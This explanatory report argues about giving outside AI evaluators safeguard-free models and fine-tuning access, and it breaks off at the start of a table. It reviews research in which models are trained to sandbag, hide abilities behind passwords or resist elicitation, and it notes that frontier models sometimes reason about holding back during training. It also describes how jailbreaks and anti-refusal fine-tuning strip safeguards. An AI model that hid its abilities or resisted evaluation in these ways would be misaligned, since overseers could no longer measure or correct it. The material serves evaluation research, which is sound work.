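# Requiring AI developers to give outside evaluators models without safeguards and the right to fine-tune them

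## What outside testers ask for and why

Frontier AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. They can write software, answer expert questions and, with the right tools, work through long computer tasks by themselves. Some of these abilities would also help someone trying to break into a network or grow a pathogen. Developers therefore test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and several also let outside evaluators (people or organizations, public or private, that are independent of the developer) test them.

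Outside evaluators often receive a model close to the one customers get, including the safeguards that stop it from giving harmful help. Many want versions without some or all of those safeguards, the right to train the model further, control over how it generates answers, and enough tools and computing time to show what it can do as an agent. Some researchers want governments to make developers provide this access.

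### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how much closer a model would bring someone to causing a specific harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, calls a skill dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Whether a skill does so depends on who is using the model. An explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to a hobbyist who has no uranium or centrifuges, but it might help a state with a civilian nuclear programme.

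Evaluators turn steps on the pathway into tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerable server or finding the fault in a laboratory protocol, and count how many the model completes. Alternatively, they compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. The two methods can give different results. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect on whether people finished the practical work.

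The developers' own staff run most of this testing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report for the British defence institute RUSI, describes the small field of outside testers. METR measures how much general-purpose work a model can do unaided. Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that nobody gave the model, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. Among government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

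Each company's own rules determine how test results affect its release decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold in a risk area until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold must also have safeguards in place during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Outside testers contribute evidence but have no vote. For GPT-5, a panel of specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a version that does not refuse requests and scored how much it would help a novice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists that exercise as part of the overall assessment for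 deployment.

If a model scores below the High threshold only because it refused test tasks, a company following rules of this kind may conclude that the model does not need the safeguards that lowered its score.

### The layers between the tester and the model

The innermost safeguard is refusal training. After a model has learned from a large amount of text, the developer trains it further on example answers and human ratings so that it declines harmful requests. The tendency to refuse is then part of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. In a test, each refusal counts as a task not done. Testers can easily spot an outright refusal, but they can mistake a vague or evasive answer for ignorance.

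Developers also begin every conversation with a system prompt, a text that may include instructions to avoid certain subjects. An evaluator who cannot read it has trouble telling whether the model lacks an ability or has been instructed not to show it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem in arguing that developers should disclose the prompt.

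Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that read the main model's inputs and outputs and block any that look dangerous. A block on a single question has the same effect as a refusal, but the chance of being blocked compounds over a long task. If a task takes 40 steps and each step has a 2 per cent chance of triggering a block that ends the run, only about 45 per cent of runs will finish, however capable the model is.

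Rate limits cap how many requests an account may send. They reduce the number of retries and make results less precise, and Charnock and colleagues note that they may prevent an evaluator from reaching statistical significance. A 30 per cent success rate has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way over 100 tasks, and about 18 points over 25 tasks.

The last concern is that developers may ban evaluators' accounts. Developers monitor for misuse and close accounts that look malicious, and a competent test of dangerous abilities almost inevitably looks malicious. A ban partway through leaves the remaining tasks untested. Evaluators who fear a ban may also leave out the most alarming questions, which are the most important ones to ask.

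### A model that can do 60 tasks and scores 30

Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 dangerous tasks, and the developer has set the danger threshold at 50. The evaluator receives a version that refuses half of all requests at random. That version completes about 30 tasks, so it passes.

Now let an attacker have the same version and simply ask again after each refusal. If every attempt carries a fresh one-in-two chance of refusal, then $k$ attempts per task give an expected score of

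$$60 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k\right)$$

which is 45 after two attempts and 52.5 after three. The attacker needs no skill to cross the line, just some patience.

An evaluator who can see the refusals might correct for them by scoring only the tasks the model attempted. The model refused 50 tasks and completed 30 of the 50 it attempted, which gives the correct score of 60 per cent. But this works only because the refusals were random, and developers aim refusal training at the most dangerous requests. If the refusals weren't random, the model might be able to complete any number of the 50 refused tasks, from none to all. Its true score could then be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent, a range that includes the danger line. To narrow that range, someone has to run the refused tasks on a version that attempts them.

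### Two quantities

The number 30 mixes up what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The fullest argument for keeping them apart comes from Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. "Pre-mitigation" means before safeguards, and a test at that stage estimates what an attacker could get from the model if every protection failed. Protections can fail in several ways. People find jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its refusals), they strip the refusals out through a commercial fine-tuning service, or a thief or an insider takes the weights. The "post-mitigation" test covers the version with safeguards on and estimates what an attacker can get from that. Neither result settles a release decision alone, and Bowen and colleagues set out what each combination would imply:

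| | Safeguards reliably refuse | Safeguards often give way |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Release is probably safe, even with the weights published | Release may still be safe, but the safeguards need work before an abler model comes |
| **Dangerous ability found** | Restricted online access may be safe; the weights must stay secure | No release in any form until the safeguards improve |

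An evaluator with access only to the released version of a model can tell which column of this table it belongs in, but has trouble telling which row.

In their own demonstration, the researchers had no versions of the four commercial models without safeguards, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough that the models almost never refused. To test the safeguards, they had a model rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that an automated filter rated unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, against 10 to 15 per cent for o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 and scored lower on the multiple-choice questions, at 55 and 45 per cent.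 If a score of 60 per cent were the threshold for dangerous ability, GPT-4o would need better safeguards before any deployment, while o1 could be deployed behind an online interface so long as OpenAI guarded the weights.

Those models are long out of date, and the measurements were limited even then. With 39 questions, the difference between 10 and 15 per cent compliance is two answers. The suggestion that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even with published weights relies heavily on a chemistry quiz, and Bowen and colleagues say the results are not a definitive safety assessment. The exercise does establish that two models with the same ability can call for opposite decisions.

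A survey of company practice in early 2025 found that developers rarely reported test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it still refused, and Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", although the models in them still refused some requests. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to the version with safeguards. That has partly changed. OpenAI reported that, by late 2025, outside organisations had tested its models in cybersecurity and biology both with and without safeguards.

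### The four requests

Outside testers' requests have changed little for some time. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, an online post written when GPT-4o fine-tuning was new, asked for model versions that do not refuse, filters switched off, fine-tuning, and token probabilities. It also reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind offered outsiders almost no fine-tuning or deeper access to their frontier models.

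Most lists of requests start with an unmitigated version of the model, a term that needs defining each time because safeguards can be removed separately. A helpful-only model is one that the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, though classifiers may still block its answers. Switching off the classifiers leaves any refusal training in place. For example, when the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI models on simulated computer networks in 2026, it had the cyber classifiers disabled, in OpenAI's words "to measure underlying capability". *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an online post, sets the minimum at a helpful-only model with no filters running.

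Developers often train a model for helpfulness and refusal at the same time. Bowen and colleagues point out that a helpful-only version may therefore not exist already, and the company may have to make one. That version should be at least as capable as the released model on harmless tasks. If the company makes it carelessly and it is less capable, the test results will again be too low.

Fine-tuning access is the right to train the model further on the evaluator's own data, usually through an interface that leaves the weights on the developer's servers. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, distinguish three kinds: supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from examples of good answers; fine-tuning with a custom loss function, where the researcher also writes the formula that defines a mistake; and reinforcement learning, where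 the model tries things and receives rewards. Evaluators want any of these because safety training tends to hide an ability rather than remove it, and a small number of new examples can bring it back. They can therefore use fine-tuning to make their own helpful-only model. They can also use it to draw out skills that ordinary prompting misses, and several experiments have measured the size of this effect.

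Sampling controls concern how the model turns its calculations into words. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each possible next token $i$ it computes a raw score $z_i$, the logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Evaluators want to set the temperature, $T$, choose how many answers to draw, and see the logarithms of the token probabilities (log-probabilities). As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the top-scoring token; higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. Suppose a model gives the correct one-token answer to a dangerous question with probability one in a thousand. An evaluator who draws 100 answers has less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 draws to be 95 per cent sure. An attacker who can make thousands of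 attempts would find the answer anyway. With the log-probabilities, an evaluator needs only one query to see how likely the model is to give it.

Finally, outside testers ask for tools and computing power. Recent models do much of their work as agents, inside software that gives them a command line, a memory and repeated steps. Evaluators call this software a scaffold or harness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that results depend heavily on it. A model may finish a task in a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions, but never complete it in a simpler one. Results also depend on the budget, measured in tokens, attempts or money. In some of the UK institute's cyber tests, scores were still rising at the largest budget anyone tried. OpenAI recommends that reports call such results lower bounds. It also recommends reporting the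 expected cost per success where evaluators can measure it, because a 5 per cent success rate can still be a concern if twenty attempts cost little.

Outside testers also need time, though it seldom appears on these lists. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Few evaluators could build a good harness in that time, let alone fine-tune a model.

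### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Much of the policy debate uses terms borrowed from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) brought these terms into arguments about AI audits, and most later writing on the subject starts from that paper. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as token probabilities or some of the internal signals (activations) that a model produces while it works. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients (the quantities that show how a change in each weight would alter the result), and the ability to fine-tune it.

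Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough, partly because there are so many possible inputs that auditors must guess which ones matter, and so they miss rare failures. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt will push a model towards a harmful answer. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient attacks on open models, which researchers then transferred to the closed ones. Casper and colleagues also argue that a finite number of questions can reveal a failure but can never show that none exists. Examining a model's internals might at least provide evidence that there are none, though they concede that the methods for doing this are imperfect. Apollo Research (2026) has since argued for deeper access where the worry is loss of control over the model itself.

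The terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" are a poor guide to what an evaluator gets, because they describe how far the evaluator can see into the model, not which safeguards are on. Charnock and colleagues class a helpful-only model with its classifiers off as black-box access, since the evaluator still sees only outputs. A company that offers "black-box access" may therefore be offering its ordinary product or something far more revealing. Writers also define the terms differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning on one's own data as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues class it as grey-box and reserve white-box for custom loss functions and full internals. Charnock and colleagues class a model's raw reasoning text as black-box, but Hurel and colleagues, who otherwise adopt their levels, class it as grey-box. A law or contract that used only these terms would specify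 very little about the access required. The EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access and leaves the meaning open.

An interface can let evaluators run white-box procedures on a model without letting them copy its weights, so the label "white-box" matters less for security than it may seem. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access. OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 already worked this way.

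### The case for testing what the public gets

If the safeguards hold and nobody steals the weights, the public only ever uses the released version, so testing that version measures the real risk. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access in AI auditing, treats black-box access as the necessary minimum partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. A company can also make this point in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use. It can argue either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the model has the ability but reliably refuses to use it. On this view, a company that has shown one need not test for the other.

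Bowen and colleagues answer that evaluations should also guide planning for the next, more capable model. They are right, but a regulator deciding on a single release may not care. A stronger answer is that nobody can show that the safeguards will hold. New jailbreaks keep appearing, so testing the safeguards gives only a lower bound on what attackers can extract. OpenAI reports that the UK institute's specialists found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited cyber content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. At least at the time of the test, the safeguarded GPT-5.5 was closer to the unmitigated version on cyber content than its refusals suggested.

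*Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by mathbabe, who audits algorithms for a living, raises a different objection. It replies to Casper and colleagues that an audit has to decide whether something is going wrong, and that whoever repairs the system should find out why. The writer's audits use all the historical data available on how a system treated real people. This argument is persuasive for a hiring tool or a hospital algorithm, but a model awaiting release has no such history, and the harm in question may come from one determined user in a million.

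Part of the objection still holds. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon does not need to understand its inner workings, and most of the four requests are ways to get better performance from the model with little access to its internals. Bucknall and Trager found in 2023 that plain sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time, preferably after some fine-tuning. Granting the requests also carries risks. A helpful-only model would help a dishonest evaluator with a cyberattack as readily as an honest one with a test, and making such a model outside the normal training process gives the developer another sensitive object to guard.

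OpenAI's stated practice falls between the two positions. It gives outside assessors public or production-ready models by default, and deeper access, including helpful-only models, "when the evaluations necessitate it". OpenAI decides when that is, and a legal requirement would take at least part of that decision away from the company.

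## Experiments with hidden abilities: what fine-tuning finds that prompting misses

Evaluators who ask for fine-tuning access assume that training draws out abilities that prompting misses. This is hard to check on an ordinary model because its full abilities aren't known. If the model fails a task under every prompt an evaluator tries, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the right prompt. Some researchers therefore take a model with a known ability, train it to hide that ability, and see which methods bring it back.

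### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, set the pattern. They trained models to do well only when a password appeared in the prompt, and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The training data combined two sets of examples:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\,y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\,y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

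Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi^{\text{weak}}$ and $\pi^{\text{strong}}$ are the weak and strong models that supply the answers. Both sets draw on the same pool of problems, so the password is the model's only cue for whether to answer like the weak model or the strong one. The model's score with the password is the known target. Someone playing the evaluator then gets the model without the password and tries to raise its score to that target.

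The main experiments covered writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining the faults in a program, and answering questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The locked models had about 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and imitated models with 1 or 7 billion. For coding and mathematics, the researchers unlocked the models with worked examples written by GPT-4. They kept a fifth of the problems out of all training and used them as the test.

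On tasks that call for a long answer, training on a single worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because its single-letter answers give a model much less information than a whole program does. Training recovered nearly the full score on everything except the code critiques.

The quality of the training examples mattered more than their number. When the weaker model Llama 7B wrote the examples, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their score with the password, no matter how many examples they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this result weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on examples from an earlier Claude.

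For some dangerous tasks, an evaluator will have no good examples to train the model on, but it can use reinforcement learning if it can recognise a correct answer. In experiments on locked models, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and critiques. It recovered less in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak at mathematics that its attempts contained few correct solutions to reward.

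*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, used the same design, and other researchers have since used its models in their own tests. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses two of them, along with the earlier paper's prompts that tell a model to underperform, and calls supervised fine-tuning the most widely adopted way to recover a hidden ability. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Hofstätter and colleagues also found that a small number of examples unlocks password-locked models. The institute later ran a harder version of the test.

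### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's version, in which a red team actively tried to fool a blue team of evaluators. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to find out which were sandbagging, meaning that they concealed what they could do. Two were, because the red team had trained them from Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. One of them, Cedar, underperformed on a broad range of tasks unless it received a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises, which are practice hacking challenges, and an unusual indentation in the text listing its tools served as its password.

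The three models with no hidden abilities were decoys. One overused double negatives, another switched to Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning, and the third was plain Llama 3.1 8B with inert layers added to make it look bigger.

For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried prompts with worked examples, and tested sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses. It also ran probes, which are simple detectors of signs of deception in a model's activations. By the end of this period, it had classified one model in five correctly and declared only Cedar fit to deploy. Prompts raised the scores of honest models about as often as those of sandbagging models, and they helped Cedar less than the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B. The probes had correctly flagged Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, so the team did not trust them.

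Then the team got another 80 person-hours and permission to train. For each test, it took one transcript of Claude solving a task and trained the model on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team's stated probability that Cedar was sandbagging went from 25 to 96 per cent. The team ran out of time before it could do the same for tasks that use tools, so it missed Oak and finished with two models out of five. When the researchers ran the missing test afterwards, training on one transcript raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, compared with 8 from prompting.

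The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which is roughly how an evaluator would make its own helpful-only version. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's scores improved, and on most tasks they dropped. This makes sense because Cedar and Oak hid their abilities by giving wrong answers rather than by refusing. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had more success with this kind of training, but Taylor and colleagues note that such work often used training data much closer to the test. An evaluator with a helpful-only model can rule out refusals as the cause of a low score, but if the model underperforms in some other way, the evaluator still needs to be able to train it on the task itself.

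### Erased knowledge and the size of the gain

Password locks exist only in laboratories, but a developer might really use unlearning, which is training that tries to make a model forget dangerous material. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to the biology knowledge of Llama 3 8B, then tried to recover that knowledge with eleven attacks. They measured the knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that stands in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Five attacks used prompts, and six tampered with the model by altering its activations, removing some of its weights, or fine-tuning it. No fine-tuning run used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps.

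These results make it possible to put a number on what training adds. The gain $G$ is the score after fine-tuning minus the best score from any prompt $p$:

$$G = S_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \max_p S_p$$

Che and colleagues report the best score from any form of tampering, so their rows in the table fit the definition a little loosely, though fine-tuning was an especially effective form. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the last column shows differences between the published scores.

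| Model tested | As found | Best prompting | Best tampering or training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Che and colleagues, biology questions** | | | | |
| Llama 3 8B, nothing erased | 70 | 75 | 71 | −4 |
| Erased with RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 23 |
| Erased with RMU + LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 25 |
| Erased with PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 32 |
| Erased with ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 33 |
| Erased with RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 35 |
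| Erased with RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 38 |
| Erased with GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 40 |
| Erased with TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 7 |
| **Taylor and colleagues, hacking challenges** | | | | |
| Oak | start | start + 8 | start + 35 | 27 |

GradDiff and TAR impaired the model's ability to write fluent text, so their results are of little use for judging a product anyone would release. For the other six methods, the gain ranges from 23 to 38 points. After prompting, several of these models still scored close to the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions. A short training run then brought them most or all of the way back to the original 70 per cent.

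The table has no row for Greenblatt and colleagues because they did not compare training with prompting. They regard their locked models as poorly suited to that comparison because they made no special effort to make the models resist jailbreaks.

Che and colleagues required each prompt attack to work on any question, so that it would draw out knowledge rather than force a particular answer. This put prompting at a disadvantage, because a real attacker can reword each question separately. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models in the study. It did at least as well on 60 models when compared with a private attack from the UK institute, which most of the researchers could not see. Most of the 65 models are snapshots from the same eight training procedures, so they are far from 65 independent tests.

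That comparison also matters for models the public can only prompt. An evaluator can fine-tune such a model and treat the result as a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might extract. Che and colleagues found some support for this. Adding tampering results to prompt results improved their predictions of how well the worst prompt attack would work, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 in one comparison. The improvement is modest, and all the models were derived from one small Llama model.

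### Does training reveal the ability or teach it?

If a model passes a virology test after an evaluator trains it on virology, the evaluator may have taught it the subject. A developer could fairly object that the released model never had the ability. Theoretical work gives this objection some support. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough examples can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) adds that the usual measures, such as accuracy or the number of examples needed, do not cleanly separate teaching an ability from drawing out one the model already has. The distinction matters, according to the same paper, because an attacker faces a higher and more predictable barrier when the ability has to be taught.

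The easiest way to rule out that fine-tuning taught the model an ability is to train on very few examples, but this only works if the test tasks differ enough from one another. One transcript cannot contain the solutions to the 78 different hacking challenges in the auditing game, but it could easily contain the solution to tic-tac-toe, another of the game's tests. The tic-tac-toe opponent always played the same way, so a model could memorise one good game and repeat it. After training, most models scored close to 100 per cent whether or not they had been hiding anything.

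Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a stricter control. They collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century, and had Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. If unlearning had really removed the facts, the retraining could not have brought back the 157, because nothing in the 628 points to them. Deeb and Roger gave the original model the same retraining and compared the two:

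$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

Since both models get the same practice with the question format, that benefit largely cancels out. For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every unlearning method that left the model's other abilities intact. This rate somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 70 per cent on four-option questions, 88 per cent of that would be about 62. Guessing alone would earn 25, so the model would have recovered about 37 of the original 45 points above chance, or roughly four-fifths of the knowledge.

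In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) trained unlearned models on text unrelated to the forgotten subject, and performance almost completely recovered. The unrelated text is unlikely to have taught the models the missing material.

Another control is a comparison model that lacks the ability. The evaluator gives both models the same training and subtracts:

$$\text{ability revealed} \approx G_{\text{tested model}} - G_{\text{comparison model}}$$

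The blue team in the auditing game used Llama 3.1 8B in this role, knowing that it had no hidden abilities. One example raised its score by 10 points on part of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, so a 10-point rise in a suspect model would have been very weak evidence of hidden ability. Subtracting Llama's gain from the suspect model's gives only a rough estimate. A weaker model may learn less from the same example, in which case the evaluator would subtract too little. Some of the 10 points may also not have come from teaching, since an unrelated coding transcript produced the same rise.

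The objection is strongest for Oak. Giving Oak its password raised its score on the hacking challenges by only 13 points, while training raised it by about 35. The red team had therefore hidden 13 points of ability, and the other 22 came from elsewhere. Training on the transcript may have taught Oak a better way of working with its tools, or it may have brought out skill that Llama 3.3 70B had never shown. Prompting had already recovered 8 of the 13 hidden points, so if only hidden ability counts, training's advantage over prompting shrinks from 27 points to 5. The training figure is also inflated because the blue team saved the model at many stages of training and kept the version that improved most on the test itself, which favours lucky results.

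The objection mostly fails for erased knowledge but partly holds for agent tasks. It matters only if attackers can't fine-tune the model themselves. If a developer publishes a model's weights or sells fine-tuning, an attacker can run the same short training and won't care where the ability came from. This is why OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss for harm before releasing it. A developer that neither publishes weights nor sells fine-tuning can fairly ask an evaluator for results on held-out tasks and a comparison model before accepting a fine-tuned score as evidence about its product.

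### Where prompting did as well

In the first row of the table, which covers the original Llama 3 8B with nothing erased, the best prompt attack scored 75 per cent and the best tampering attack 71. A short training run had little to find because nothing was suppressing the model's abilities. An evaluator who only had prompts therefore cannot add 30 points to every score to be safe, because the right number might be 38 or zero, depending on how the developer has suppressed the ability.

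Prompting can also defeat shallow suppression. Doshi and Stickland found that putting five worked examples in the prompt, or rephrasing the question, could raise accuracy on unlearned material more than tenfold. Such a rise is possible only if accuracy starts below 10 per cent. If the questions offer four options, that is worse than guessing, so part of the recovery may just be the model giving valid answers again. Che and colleagues recovered far less when they prompted models treated with RMU, one of the two methods Doshi and Stickland tested. Their best prompting attack raised the score only from 26 to 34.

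How experimenters create a sandbagging model also affects the result. Before the main auditing game, the teams held a trial round with simpler models. The red team had trained some of these on answers from a model instructed to underperform, and they sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other through prompting, and accused none of the honest ones. The main game was harder because Cedar and Oak copied the ordinary mistakes of a real, weaker model.

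Some newer methods try to match fine-tuning by working on the model's internal signals (activations). *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) compares activations from about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagging runs and scores the result on held-out questions. For password-locked models, the honest activations come from running the model with its password. An outside evaluator would have no such password for a real model and would also need access to its activations, which a fine-tuning interface normally doesn't provide.

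### From artificial locks to real models

Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why a real hidden ability might be harder to recover than a locked one. A password lock is a simple rule, while a real model's behaviour may depend on its situation in complicated ways. The researchers had also trained their strong models to excel at the task they then hid, which may have made the ability easier to recover. To test how much it mattered that the locks were added late, they built toy models with 18 million weights and locked some of them from the start of training. Those took two to four times as many examples to unlock. The absolute number was still small, but the toy models only composed simple functions, so the result may not apply to frontier models.

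How a model learned a fact can also affect the results. Deeb and Roger ran one of their tests on invented birthdays, which they taught the model before making it forget them. Their results suggest that tests on planted facts may make unlearning look more durable than it is for facts from a model's original training. Experiments with planted facts can therefore understate what fine-tuning recovers, although experiments with artificial locks may overstate it.

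The honest models in the auditing game show more directly how tests can understate abilities that nobody has hidden. Training the double-negative model on one example raised its score by 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Taylor and colleagues treat such rises as false alarms because the blue team's job was to catch cheating, but an evaluator measuring danger would want to count those points. The researchers conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than proving it was deliberate, and they recommend that developers train models on the tasks being tested before trusting the scores.

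That advice assumes a model that does not resist, but in 2026 several groups built models that might. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to underperform in ways that left reinforcement learning with few successes to reward, and these models withstood attempts to draw out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a model designed to be as robust as possible to recovery by training, with a built-in classifier that separates easy cases from hard ones. A dishonest developer could presumably do something similar.

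*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a study by Ryd and colleagues, looked for ways to recover hidden abilities that exceed those of any available teacher. It used weaker models to write the examples and judge the answers in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to score well with the judge without solving the problem. Training the model to imitate the weak examples first broke its habit of underperforming, and reinforcement learning could then recover the remaining performance. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* reports that the combination recovered 88 to 99 per cent of full performance, even when the supervisor was an 8-billion-parameter Llama. To use this method, an evaluator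 would need an interface that offers reinforcement learning as well as training on examples.

The combination failed when the model could distinguish training from deployment. It could then perform well during training and return to sandbagging afterwards. Evaluators who train a model through a special interface, on tasks that look like tests, may make it easier for the model to distinguish training from deployment.

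Current reasoning models bring further difficulties. Greenblatt, Che and Taylor all measured recovery on older open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion weights. Taylor and colleagues warn that reasoning models often develop a distinctive style of thinking, which training on another model's transcripts could disrupt. Fine-tuning might then produce a score that is too low, which is the error it is supposed to correct. Jang and colleagues also found that current frontier models, when they have enough information about how they are being trained, sometimes reason explicitly about holding back their exploration, and do so more often when they get that information indirectly from their surroundings. Evaluators who can read the reasoning have some chance of noticing this, so they have good reason to ask for the reasoning text as well as the right to train.

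## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss: assuming an attacker holds the weights

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Users can train the models further, including for harmful purposes, and OpenAI cannot recall the models or add safeguards to them later. Before the release, its researchers therefore trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then tested it.

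Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker may retrain the model before using it. They call their own version of this retraining malicious fine-tuning.

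### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The imagined attacker knows machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This limit seems to rest more on know-how than on money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training run for the larger model at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million, excluding any failed experiments.

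The researchers simulated this attacker using OpenAI's best training methods. They began with anti-refusal training, which rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general science questions. They then trained it in the two dangerous fields, using specialist biology questions it could answer with a web browser and cybersecurity capture-the-flag challenges it worked through at a command line. OpenAI also tracks whether models can speed up AI research, but the researchers left that out because they thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and that a little more training would not change this.

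OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its High threshold. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also compared the altered model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see how much it would add to what an attacker could already download.

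### What the training added

In biology, the altered model did well on written knowledge but poorly on debugging laboratory work. The table draws on the paper and the model card, and its baselines are percentages.

| Biology test | Human baseline | Altered gpt-oss against the baseline | Against o3 |
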